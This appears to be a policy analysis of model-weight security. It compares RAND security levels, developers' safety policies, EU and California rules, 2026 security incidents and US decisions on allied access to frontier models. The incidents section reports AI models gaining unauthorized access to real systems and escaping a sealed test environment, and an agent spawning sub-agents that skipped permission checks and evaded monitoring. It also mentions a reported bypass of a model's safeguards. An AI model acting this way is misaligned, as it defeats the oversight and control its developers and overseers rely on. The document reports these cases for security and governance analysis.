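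Controls SC-8(1) and SC-29 protect the links between a developer's sites. At each end of a link, the draft requires at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers, with the second encrypting the output of the first. An attacker who knows of a secret flaw in one manufacturer's device must still get past the other device.

If each device had a 1 in 100 chance of containing a flaw that the attacker could use, the chance that both did would be 1 in 10,000, provided the flaws were independent. They may not be, because two manufacturers may buy the same chip or use the same software, and a single flaw could then open both devices. The link is also less reliable in daily use, because it stops when either device fails. Even two devices may not be enough to protect a long-distance connection against the most capable states.

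Each device needs a certificate at Level 3 or higher under FIPS 140-3, the standard for cryptographic modules. The United States and Canada jointly run the testing program that issues these certificates, and Australia relies on it only for data below SECRET.

### Protecting ideas as well as weights

A company that protects its weights perfectly could still lose its lead if a competitor learned how it trained the model. On July 20, 2026, RAND published an extension of its framework that covers what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. About every eight months from 2012 to 2023, such improvements halved the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance.

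Stolen weights give a thief one working model that can be used immediately. A stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterward, but the thief needs chips, data and skilled engineers to build one. The method is therefore most useful to a rival company or a state with its own AI program, while a small criminal group would usually gain more from the weights.

Insights are also much harder to contain. They are scattered across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and some of the most valuable can be explained in a short conversation. Over a connection slowed to RAND's SL4 limit, sending two terabytes would take 20 years, but sending a one-page description of a training method would take about a second.

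Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack methods in the same nine categories as before. Most carry over from the 2024 list, but they count six as new, including coaxing information out of employees, learning it from former employees and reading it over someone's shoulder. Experts thought even amateurs could carry out several of the 44, such as using exposed passwords and exploiting badly configured systems, because these methods depend on the defender's mistakes.

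The five proposed insight security levels are matched to the same five attackers. The main defense is compartmentalization, or dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it. At the second level, this is an informal habit of telling only the teams that need to know. The third level adds formal compartments with access lists and codewords, much like the rules for signals intelligence in 1953. At the fourth, encryption separates the compartments, and staff face travel rules and must report certain relationships. The fifth rules out remote work and may require employees to live on site. Nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

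Protecting a company's insights at the highest level would heavily burden research, since new ideas often come from combining work in different areas. A company may choose a lower level for its insights than for its weights, for example SL2 rather than SL4. But the two aren't entirely separate, because someone with access to the weights can work out some of the methods behind them. A developer that placed its weights in an ally's data center might therefore reveal some of these methods, unless the hardware kept the host from reading the weights.

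The evidence for these levels is thinner than for the weight levels. It comes mainly from 20 experts, ten who attended a workshop in May 2025 and ten who sent in their views. They agreed on the basics and on the danger from insiders, but their opinions on physical protection depended on their background. Some cybersecurity specialists questioned whether measures such as soundproofing and shielding were worth the cost, while most experts with an intelligence background considered them essential against states. The intelligence veterans may know of attacks that the others have never seen, or they may favor the methods they are used to.

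### Grading the damage and grading the attacker

RAND's security levels are based on how capable an attacker a system should withstand, whereas classification levels such as SECRET are based mainly on the damage that a leak would cause. A security level also describes the place where a copy is kept, so the same weights could be at SL4 in one data center and SL2 in another, whereas a classification applies to every copy of the information.

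The two scales can give different results for the same model. If a model could help a small group build a biological weapon, a leak could cause exceptionally grave damage, which would point to TOP SECRET. But if the most capable states already had models just as good, they would have little reason to steal it. The most worrying thieves would then be terrorists, whom RAND places among the attackers for SL3. In another case, a rival state might badly want a model of mainly commercial value for its own industry. The theft might do moderate damage to national security, but only SL5 would be designed to withstand a top-priority attempt to steal the model.

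Government classifications and RAND's security levels overlap somewhat. Britain considers the likely attacker when it defines SECRET and OFFICIAL, and RAND's SL5 benchmark includes protection equivalent to what the United States requires for its most tightly held top-secret intelligence. But a system approved for TOP SECRET is not necessarily at SL5. The case of Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba from inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade, shows why.

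The scales also respond differently when attackers improve. A document stays SECRET when hackers become more skilled, because the harm from a leak has not changed, but an unchanged system built to SL3 can fall below that level if criminals learn a technique that only states used to have. RAND defined its attackers by people and money, so AI agents that do part of a hacker's work could have the same effect by increasing what an attacker can do with $10,000.

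RAND deliberately does not decide which models need which level. A government that used its own classification system for weights would have to decide that separately, by judging who would want each model and what they could do with it. It would then have to retest the protections as attackers improved, even if the weights' classification stayed the same.

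## Comparing the security commitments of AI developers and regulators

RAND did not specify which models need which level, so developers make most of these decisions for now in their own safety policies, which they can change. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated such a policy in 2025. Most efforts to manage the risks were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices legal requirements.

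Protecting model weights is one of the most common promises AI developers make. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a 2025 survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists 11 policies that include it. Only nine policies had capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. At least two developers therefore promised to protect weights without tying the protection to what a model can do.

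To rely on a security commitment, an allied government would need to know which models it covers, which attackers it is meant to protect against, what the safeguards are and who checks them.

### What Anthropic promises now

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published the most detail. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, the company will maintain or improve these safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage.

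Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards should stop most thieves, but not the most capable ones. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, quotes an earlier version of the policy, in which the attackers to be stopped included hacktivists, organized criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary insiders and state programs that use broad, untargeted techniques. The same division seems to hold today. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the company's report, puts sophisticated insiders and states with novel chains of software flaws outside the scope of ASL-3. Anthropic also said that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet stop such attackers.

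Anthropic narrowed the list on May 14, 2025, the same month that it activated ASL-3. It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but it now excluded all sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the weapons threat comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that they would be more likely to get one by bypassing the public version's safeguards than by theft. It added that few employees were capable of stealing the weights. This is a reasonable estimate of likelihood, but a single employee who posted the weights online would give everyone a model without safeguards at once.

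The August report listed ten controls on weights, including a limit on outgoing bandwidth, two-person approval for access, hardware security keys, hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts, and a rule that only approved programs may run. Several match RAND's safeguards for SL3. However, Anthropic withheld its caveats on six of the ten and did not say which six, so an outsider can't tell whether, for example, the two-person rule has exceptions.

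Some of Anthropic's other measures would be familiar to a government security officer. In October 2024 the company planned to plant fake model weights as bait for intruders and to sweep its premises regularly for listening devices. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company began an effort in April 2026 that reduced the number of accounts with standing access to weights or customer data and made computing clusters block all outgoing traffic by default. It temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, which suggests that much had been left to do.

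A developer usually rents much of its computing power, and the LessWrong post argues that weights are at most as safe as the company that hosts them. According to the post, if corporate spies are in scope, so are spies at the hosting companies, and Anthropic probably could not stop them. How far this is true depends on whether a host's staff can access the decrypted weights, which outsiders do not know. The same question would arise if an ally's data center hosted the weights.

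### What Anthropic recommends but does not promise

For more dangerous models, the policy separates Anthropic's own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends that the industry have security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" once a model can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, or can automate AI research. Anthropic does not commit to SL4 in either case. In the weapons case, it promises protection at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses. In the research case, it promises to complete ambitious security projects and to keep and analyze detailed records of its AI development.

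A model crosses the threshold for automated research if it could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects a doubling in the speed of AI progress, plausibly because of automation. In an amended securities filing of November 10, 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of the progress it expected, not what it had observed. Under Anthropic's own recommendation, the industry should now have roughly SL4 security for such models.

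The first version of the policy, from 2023, was firmer and committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI. Anthropic dropped that approach in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier.

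That argument is weaker for weight theft than for some other risks. If a rival releases a dangerous model, Anthropic's restraint may achieve little. But if Anthropic has the best model, a thief would gain something they could not already get from a careless rival. The policy partly allows for this. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is ahead and that no competitor will soon catch up, it promises to delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. If all relevant competitors have strong safeguards, it promises to match them. Neither promise covers the situations in between, where the company probably expects to be most of the time.

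In its SL4 recommendation, Anthropic would set security against the strongest plausible attackers that are not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. Those inside the regime "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights". By the same reasoning, an agreement among allied governments could lower the protection they need against one another, though not against outside states. But no intelligence service is likely to accept such an assurance without verifying it.

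Anthropic also publishes goals, which it does not regard as hard commitments. In its October 2026 roadmap, it aimed to complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements by July 1, 2027, and added physical security for its own data centers. In May, according to its *Previous goals*, Anthropic had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes of isolated research environments, a feature of RAND's SL5, and planned to run some models in isolated environments in the near future. The prototypes mostly tested how much isolation would reduce productivity, not the physical protection.

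### Who checks Anthropic

Anthropic's specialists draft its risk reports, and the chief executive and a designated safety officer approve them. At least 200 employees can read the full text. About once a year, a third party reviews whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether the safeguards work.

Outside experts must review a risk report only if it covers a model past the automated-research threshold and its redactions stop readers from judging the conclusions. The November announcement may bring this rule into effect. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a review. It had not done so for the August report, according to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a blogger's commentary. METR reviewed part of the February report, but its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covered automated research, not how the company guards its weights.

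### OpenAI's rules in transition

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model with High capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a model with Critical capability, it also requires safeguards during development. This distinction matters for preventing theft because someone can steal a model months before its release.

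Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, High capability in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, or AI self-improvement triggers security controls. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical capability. The same post, as published on another site, asked OpenAI to follow Anthropic in stating which attackers it planned to resist, and to allow outside audits or at least share the results of security tests.

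OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the advisory group also reviews reports on whether the safeguards are effective. Everyone involved works for the company or sits on its board.

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices fit California's law and the EU code of practice. It has a section on security, but OpenAI (2026) described the older framework, from 2025, as the foundation. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company began rewriting the older framework in August. It had decided that its unreleased Astra system might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, for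 which the 2025 framework specified no response. Another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

OpenAI said it was monitoring all use of Astra as an agent, including in training, and would recommend security controls to outside testers. These precautions are useful, but they concern what the model does, so an ally cannot learn from them which thieves OpenAI can keep out. No finished replacement for the 2025 framework appears to be public.

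### Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

Google DeepMind made the most direct use of RAND's scale. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it recommended SL2 for models that could give substantial help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. Like Anthropic's SL4 column, these recommendations were for the field as a whole.

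xAI's August 2025 framework set a single aim, to prevent a motivated attacker who does not work for a state from stealing critical information about its models. Meta's framework of February 2025 tied its strictest protection to models with critical risk. Only a small number of experts would have access, with protection against theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practical. The last condition lets cost limit the protection, and an outsider could hardly prove that Meta had broken the promise. All three companies may have changed their policies since.

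### Binding rules and advice

The EU's AI Act contains the most direct legal duty to secure AI models. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, but the Act has no scale for what is adequate.

A code of practice published in July 2025 adds detail to the Act. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that signing is voluntary, but that a company can use the code to demonstrate compliance with the Act. Each signatory must set a security goal that names the attackers its safeguards should stop. These must include insiders, as well as outsiders who do not work for a state. The company also considers other attackers it expects, so it has some discretion over how seriously to plan for attacks by states.

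The code lists safeguards such as encryption, restricted access, checks on staff and a register of where every copy of the weights is stored. A company may substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives. The security commitment does not cover a model less capable than one anyone can download, which makes sense because a thief would gain little from stealing it.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, including how they secure unreleased weights against insiders and outsiders, and then to follow it. A violation can cost up to $1 million, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as one. The law may discourage precise commitments, because it is much easier to show that a company broke a promise to have two people approve every copy than a promise to use "appropriate" controls.

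| Rule | Force | Requirement for weights | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | Adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models | European Commission |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary; one way to show compliance | Named attackers and listed safeguards, or equivalents | EU AI Office, which receives each signatory's framework |
| California SB 53 | Binding | Publish and follow the company's own framework | State attorney general |
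| Five-country guidance of 2024 | Advice | Isolated storage, hardware-protected keys, two-person access | Nobody |
| Five Eyes statement of June 2026 | Advice | None specific to weights | Nobody |

The last two rows are the only joint Five Eyes material in the table, and neither binds a developer. Muncaster (2026) reported in *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats* that the June statement's advice is meant for organizations in general. Following it would make theft from a developer harder, as it would for any other organization. Britain's plan for best practice with AI companies is also voluntary, and the American proposals for graded levels have not become rules.

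### How the commitments compare with RAND's levels

Only two developers in the next table name a RAND level themselves. The other matches are inferences from the attackers each document covers, and they describe what a policy aims for, not what the company has achieved.

| Commitment | Trigger | Attackers named | Closest level | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 | Help with known types of chemical or biological weapons | Criminals, corporate spies, ordinary insiders, untargeted state programs | SL3 against outsiders; lower against insiders | Inferred |
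| Anthropic, advice to industry | New weapons or automated research | Well-resourced groups; top states for automated research | SL4 | Stated |
| OpenAI, 2025 | High capability in any of three areas | None | Unclear | – |
| Google DeepMind, 2025, advice to industry | Weapons, cyberattacks or AI research | Those in RAND's definitions | SL2 to SL4 | Stated |
| xAI, 2025 | None specific to weights | Motivated non-state attackers | SL2 or SL3 | Inferred |
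| Meta, 2025 | Critical risk | None | Unclear | – |
| EU code | Systemic risk | Non-state outsiders, insiders, others the company expects | About SL3 | Inferred |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developer | None specified | No level | – |

The inferred matches are rough. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders as well as criminal groups, so a company that excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats it commits to stop falls short of SL3, however good its defenses against hackers are. The phrase "non-state attackers" covers both a lone professional and a well-funded criminal group, which RAND places one level apart.

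None of these developers promises SL5, and the two that mention SL4 recommend it for the industry. Allies worried about Chinese or Russian intelligence services would find no firm commitment in the table to security that could stop those services' best operations.

### One model under two policies

Suppose a developer trains a model that can break into well-defended networks on its own but is little help with weapons and could not replace a research team.

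Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, this model would have at least High capability in cyberattacks, so it would need security controls. If it reached Critical capability, OpenAI would also have to put safeguards in place during development.

The same model might cross no threshold at Anthropic, whose policy covers known weapons, new weapons, misaligned AI in important roles, and automated research, but has no threshold for cyberattacks. Heavy internal use could bring the model under the misalignment threshold, but the measures there are meant to stop the model from sabotaging the company's work, not to protect the model from theft.

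| What the model can do | OpenAI, 2025 framework | Anthropic, July 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Break into networks | Security controls; attackers not named | No threshold specific to this ability |
| Also help novices make known weapons | Security controls; attackers not named | ASL-3, with attackers named |
| Also automate AI research | Security controls; response to Critical not specified | Ambitious security projects; SL4 as advice to industry |

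The two written policies would therefore protect the model differently, and which one is stricter depends on what the model can do. If it could also help novices make weapons, Anthropic's commitment would be clearer. Google DeepMind recommended SL2 for that ability in 2025, so Anthropic's safeguards would cover attacks by a well-funded criminal group, while Google DeepMind's recommended level would not.

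Anthropic has been more careful than its thresholds require. It withheld Claude Mythos 5 from general release because of the model's hacking ability, and it began its security drive in April partly because a model of that class would attract well-resourced attackers. But an ally that wants a dependable rule cannot count on the company to make the same choice next time.

### How outsiders scored the policies

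In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues published an evaluation of 12 companies' frameworks. They did the work for SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risk management. They derived 65 weighted criteria from established practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, scored each company on every criterion, and published the reasons and supporting quotations.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the group's best practice on each criterion would have scored 54%.

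| Area | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks, including security | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The last column suggests companies could improve a good deal by copying one another. Governance has the widest gap, perhaps because other industries already have audit committees and risk officers to imitate. Yet seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and without such a limit it is hard to judge whether SL2 or SL4 is enough.

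The scores are only indirect evidence of how well companies protect model weights. They measure published commitments, so a company's score could be much better or worse than its actual security. They also cover many topics besides security against theft. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring was partly subjective and assessed whether a commitment existed, not how good it was. Anthropic has since replaced the framework they scored, so its 34% does not apply to the current one.

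Stelling and colleagues' findings on wording probably remain relevant. They found that companies often reserved discretion with phrases such as "as appropriate", and that several judged their own risk relative to competitors. If every developer judges risk this way, all of them can lower their standards together without any one appearing to fall behind. Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had become weaker over time without a clear explanation. Anthropic's policy now has a detailed change log, which at least lets readers see when a commitment is removed.

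### Incidents in 2026

The year's known security incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI do not appear to have exposed weights, but they show which routes people and AI agents have already found.

In April, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained an access key. The key let them use several models, including the restricted Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. Anthropic blocked this access the same day it found out. The contractors could send questions to Mythos Preview but could not copy its weights. The incident shows allied governments that a developer's suppliers can undermine access rules even if nobody copies the weights.

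In October the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. According to eSecurity Planet's report that month, the agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customer contact and account details but no model weights, and said Cathedral had exaggerated the danger.

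The intrusion is consistent with Anthropic's claim that it separates its networks, because a break-in on the business side did not lead to the weights. It would be much stronger evidence if Cathedral had tried to reach the weights and failed. The speed of the intrusion is still worrying, because RAND allows an SL2 attacker several weeks. Internal messages can also reveal who has access to the weights or how the company trains its models.

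In the other October case, TechSpot reported that police had arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed weights. Even if the accusation is true, the device would have recorded plans and research ideas, not weights. But a two-person rule for copying weights has to stop the kind of employee who would plant such a device. That employee may also count as a sophisticated insider, whom ASL-3 does not cover.

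AI models can also breach security themselves. On July 30 Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests, after an outside evaluator's environment had mistakenly allowed internet access. OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment through an unknown flaw. Anthropic now considers the risk of its own models hacking their way out alongside the risk of weight theft. The same block on outgoing traffic can help against both, if those who run the tests, including governments, also apply it.

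Anthropic's August report describes a smaller incident that bears more directly on whether the company would notice a theft. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks and that the company's monitoring did not cover. Anthropic found out only because one of them deleted many computing jobs. It believes the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm this. A thief who only copied files would not have alerted the company in this way.

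## Government control over allied access to frontier models

The US government increasingly decides which foreigners have access to the strongest American AI models. Its decisions since 2024 show how much weight it has given to a recipient's security.

### The defense-export exemption of 2024

Comparable safeguards have made it easier for some allies to get American arms. An American company normally needs a State Department license to send military equipment, or technical data about it, to another country. In a defense law for fiscal year 2024, Congress told the department to exempt Australia and Britain if it could certify that each country had export controls comparable to the American ones and offered a comparable exemption for transfers to the United States (Crowell & Moring, *DDTC Publishes ITAR Amendments to Implement the AUKUS Exemption*). The department certified both countries'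 controls to Congress on August 15, 2024 (Sidley 2024), and the exemption took effect on September 1.

The required finding concerned national law, above all whether each country could stop people from passing on American technology without permission. It did not cover the security of particular computer systems. When a commenter urged the three governments to harmonize their cybersecurity standards, the US State Department replied in the final version of the rule, *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), that this was outside the rule's scope.

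Suppose an American manufacturer wants to send drawings of an armored vehicle's gearbox to a factory in Adelaide. It needs no license if it meets these conditions:

- The manufacturer has registered with the State Department and is eligible to export.
- The factory is an "Authorized User", meaning that it has accepted a set of compliance terms and passed a government review.
- The drawings stay within the territory of the three countries.
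- The drawings are not on the Excluded Technology List.

Some sales also require certification to Congress. The factory would normally need American authorization to send the drawings to New Zealand later.

By the end of 2025, more than 700 British and Australian organizations had become Authorized Users. The exemption can also cover classified items. A related provision lets Australians and Britons who hold another nationality handle classified items if they have a clearance equivalent to SECRET or above from any of the three governments.

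The excluded list includes certain missile technology, classified equipment for attacking satellites, and some anti-tamper features. The department found that, over three months, the list ruled out the exemption for about 18% of license requests for the two countries. It processed those requests in 16.6 days on average, though this figure does not show how many it refused. One commenter complained that an exclusion for submarine technology would disrupt AUKUS, the three countries' defense partnership, which is building Australia's nuclear-powered submarines. The department kept the exclusion, saying it still needed to review such transfers to protect critical technologies.

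A country that Congress had left out could not qualify for the new exemption by having comparable controls. When another commenter asked the department to add Canada, it answered that the law did not include Canada, which has its own exemption under a different legal authority. The new exemption does not cover New Zealand either. Congress had chosen two allies before anyone compared their controls with the American ones, though both still needed a finding that their controls were comparable before they could get access.

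### The 2025 rule on exporting weights

The Biden administration put model weights under export control for the first time in January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule applied to closed weights, which the developer does not publish, if training the model had taken at least 10²⁶ operations. A common approximation is six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, in the training data. The trillion-parameter model from earlier examples would therefore reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens:

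10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹³ tokens

The threshold measured the computation used to train a model rather than its capability, so a developer with more efficient methods could have stayed below it with an equally capable model. The rule partly accounted for capability by exempting any closed model less capable than the best open one, even above 10²⁶ operations, because controlling such weights would achieve little.

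The US export rule gave preferential treatment to eighteen close allies, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), an analysis by two British academics. The group included all four of America's Five Eyes partners. Companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries could export controlled model weights without individual authorization, except to countries under an arms embargo. The rule also capped imports of computing power for most countries outside the group.

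The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which wrote the rule, also planned security conditions for storing the most advanced models abroad. Its announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025), promised access to models and large groups of chips for "entities and destinations" willing to accept certain safety and security measures, but did not specify a level of protection comparable to RAND's. That promise is the closest any of these decisions came to offering access to weights in return for security.

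The government gave two main reasons for the rule. It wanted to keep advanced models away from people who might use them for weapons, cyberattacks or mass surveillance, and it wanted the infrastructure for training frontier models to stay in the United States and closely allied countries. Allies in the middle tier objected to being ranked below the 18.

The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect, and did not replace it. The Commerce Department said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with the many second-tier countries, but it did not argue that allied data centers were insecure. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the government as having a "non-enforcement policy", so the text may have remained in the regulations. Either way, allies lost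 a published set of conditions they could have prepared to meet.

### The order of June 12, 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for developers and the government to work together on frontier model releases. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used compulsory powers against one developer.

On June 12, the US government sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could access two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable was for general use, while Mythos had looser safeguards and was for vetted users. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that the order covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees. A British official with a security clearance came under the same restriction as a Canadian student. The five countries' cybersecurity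 centers signed their joint warning about AI that same month.

Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at such short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. A US official confirmed the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

The letter cited national security without describing the danger in detail. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Press reports said an American company had warned the government about a bypass that gave access to the model's full hacking abilities, including finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them.

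Anthropic disputed the danger. It had seen the technique find a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and said other public models could find them without a bypass. No tester had found a method that disabled the safeguards broadly. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted it to do so through a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this argument. Officials may have had evidence they did not share, but they published nothing that would let an outsider decide between the two accounts.

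Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before its release. Britain had therefore contributed to the evidence that the model was safe enough to sell, but its citizens still lost access.

Two weeks later, on June 26, the Commerce Department exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the order, but only for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved use by a set of American organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, international access to Fable 5 returned on July 1, 19 days after the shutdown, with tighter guardrails. Its users did not have to improve their own security in the meantime.

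The 2024 reforms did not help British and Australian users during those weeks. The defense exemption lifts State Department licensing requirements, while the June order came from the Commerce Department. Commerce had also eased its own rules for the two countries in April 2024, but a specific order to one company could still require a license for everyone.

### Approved partners and unpublished criteria

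Meanwhile, the White House asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of government-approved partners. The stated concern was again the model's capabilities. Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* cites a source who said that OpenAI and the administration considered the model "on par" with Mythos. OpenAI agreed to the request, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

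Sources disagree about how much choice the companies had. In July, CNBC's sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the lists of partners who could use their strongest cybersecurity models, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. A White House official denied this, telling reporters that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies" (Quartz, 2026). Both accounts could be partly true, since a company that has just seen a competitor lose two products overnight has good reason to agree to a voluntary request.

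On August 4, developers went to Washington to review a draft framework for vetting models before release. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House planned to show the details only to companies that might take part and had no plans to publish them. If the framework contains security requirements for foreign users, an allied government may not know what they are, which would make it hard to invest in meeting them.

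### The dispute over British testing

Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal right to test American models before release. It depends on voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, as Reuters journalist Sandle reported in August. The developers can therefore withdraw access without breaking any law, and the US government can ask them to do so.

Ministers from the five countries met in Sydney and committed to work with industry on timely access to frontier models. About a week later, on September 1, Anthropic announced Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Fable 5.1 was for general use, but Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to American organizations. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that it was the first Anthropic model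 to bypass the institute before release. British testers therefore had to wait for the less restricted version, although British customers could already use Fable 5.1.

The institute did test OpenAI's Astra that week, although OpenAI put Astra's hacking ability in its highest risk category. A strict rule against foreign testing of dangerous models would presumably have stopped that test too.

The reason became clearer on September 24, when Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. Both had released further models two days earlier. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report on September 25, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

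A senior American official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before sharing the models with partners. This is a reasonable argument for a short delay, because if a model can find unknown flaws in common software, whoever has it first can fix or exploit them first. But the argument would apply equally to a foreign laboratory with perfect security.

The same official also said that the models came from American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's work with both governments in the weeks before the Fable 5 launch. The Americans may have tested that model first, but Anthropic's statement does not give the order of testing.

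Politics also played a part. President Trump had said that "globalist" organizations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). He also wanted developers largely to regulate themselves, while British Prime Minister Andy Burnham was calling for common international safety standards.

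On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position and that American developers could again give the institute early access. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) says that representatives for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately answer Reuters' questions. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the change followed private lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and also covered Google DeepMind's models. Neither account mentions any improvement in the institute's security. As of early December 2026, no official text of the reversal appears to be public, nor does any later change.

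The security complaint that did surface that weekend was about the developers. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the British institute, told the Guardian that AI companies could not prevent a hostile country from stealing their models. If he is right, a copy in a well-guarded British facility might be safer than the original, but it would still give thieves another target.

### The stated grounds compared

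The table treats the reasons officials gave, or the press reported, separately from how well the recipient would protect a model.

| Decision | Recipient's safeguards | Sensitivity of the technology | Nationality and politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense exemption, August 2024 | Comparable export controls required | Listed items excluded | Congress named two countries |
| Weights rule, January 2025 | Security conditions for storage abroad | Threshold of 10²⁶ operations | 18 allies preferred |
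| Rescission, May 2025 | Not a stated ground | Not a stated ground | Burden on US companies; relations with second-tier countries |
| Order to Anthropic, June 12, 2026 | Not assessed | Hacking ability and a bypass of safeguards | All foreign nationals |
| Exemptions for Mythos 5, June 26 | "Trusted partners"; criteria unpublished | Not a stated ground | Approved use by American organizations |
| Return of Fable 5, July 1 | No known condition | Tighter guardrails | Foreign users readmitted |
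| Request on British testing, September | Not a stated ground | Risk to US systems | American review first |
| Reported reversal, October | Not a reported ground | Not a reported ground | British lobbying |

Only the decisions of August 2024 and January 2025 included the recipient's safeguards as a published condition. Both went through formal rule-making, which gave officials time to define what they wanted from other countries. The 2026 decisions were quick responses to particular models. An agency that learns of a dangerous bypass can't inspect allied computer systems within a day, but it can send a letter restricting access by foreign persons.

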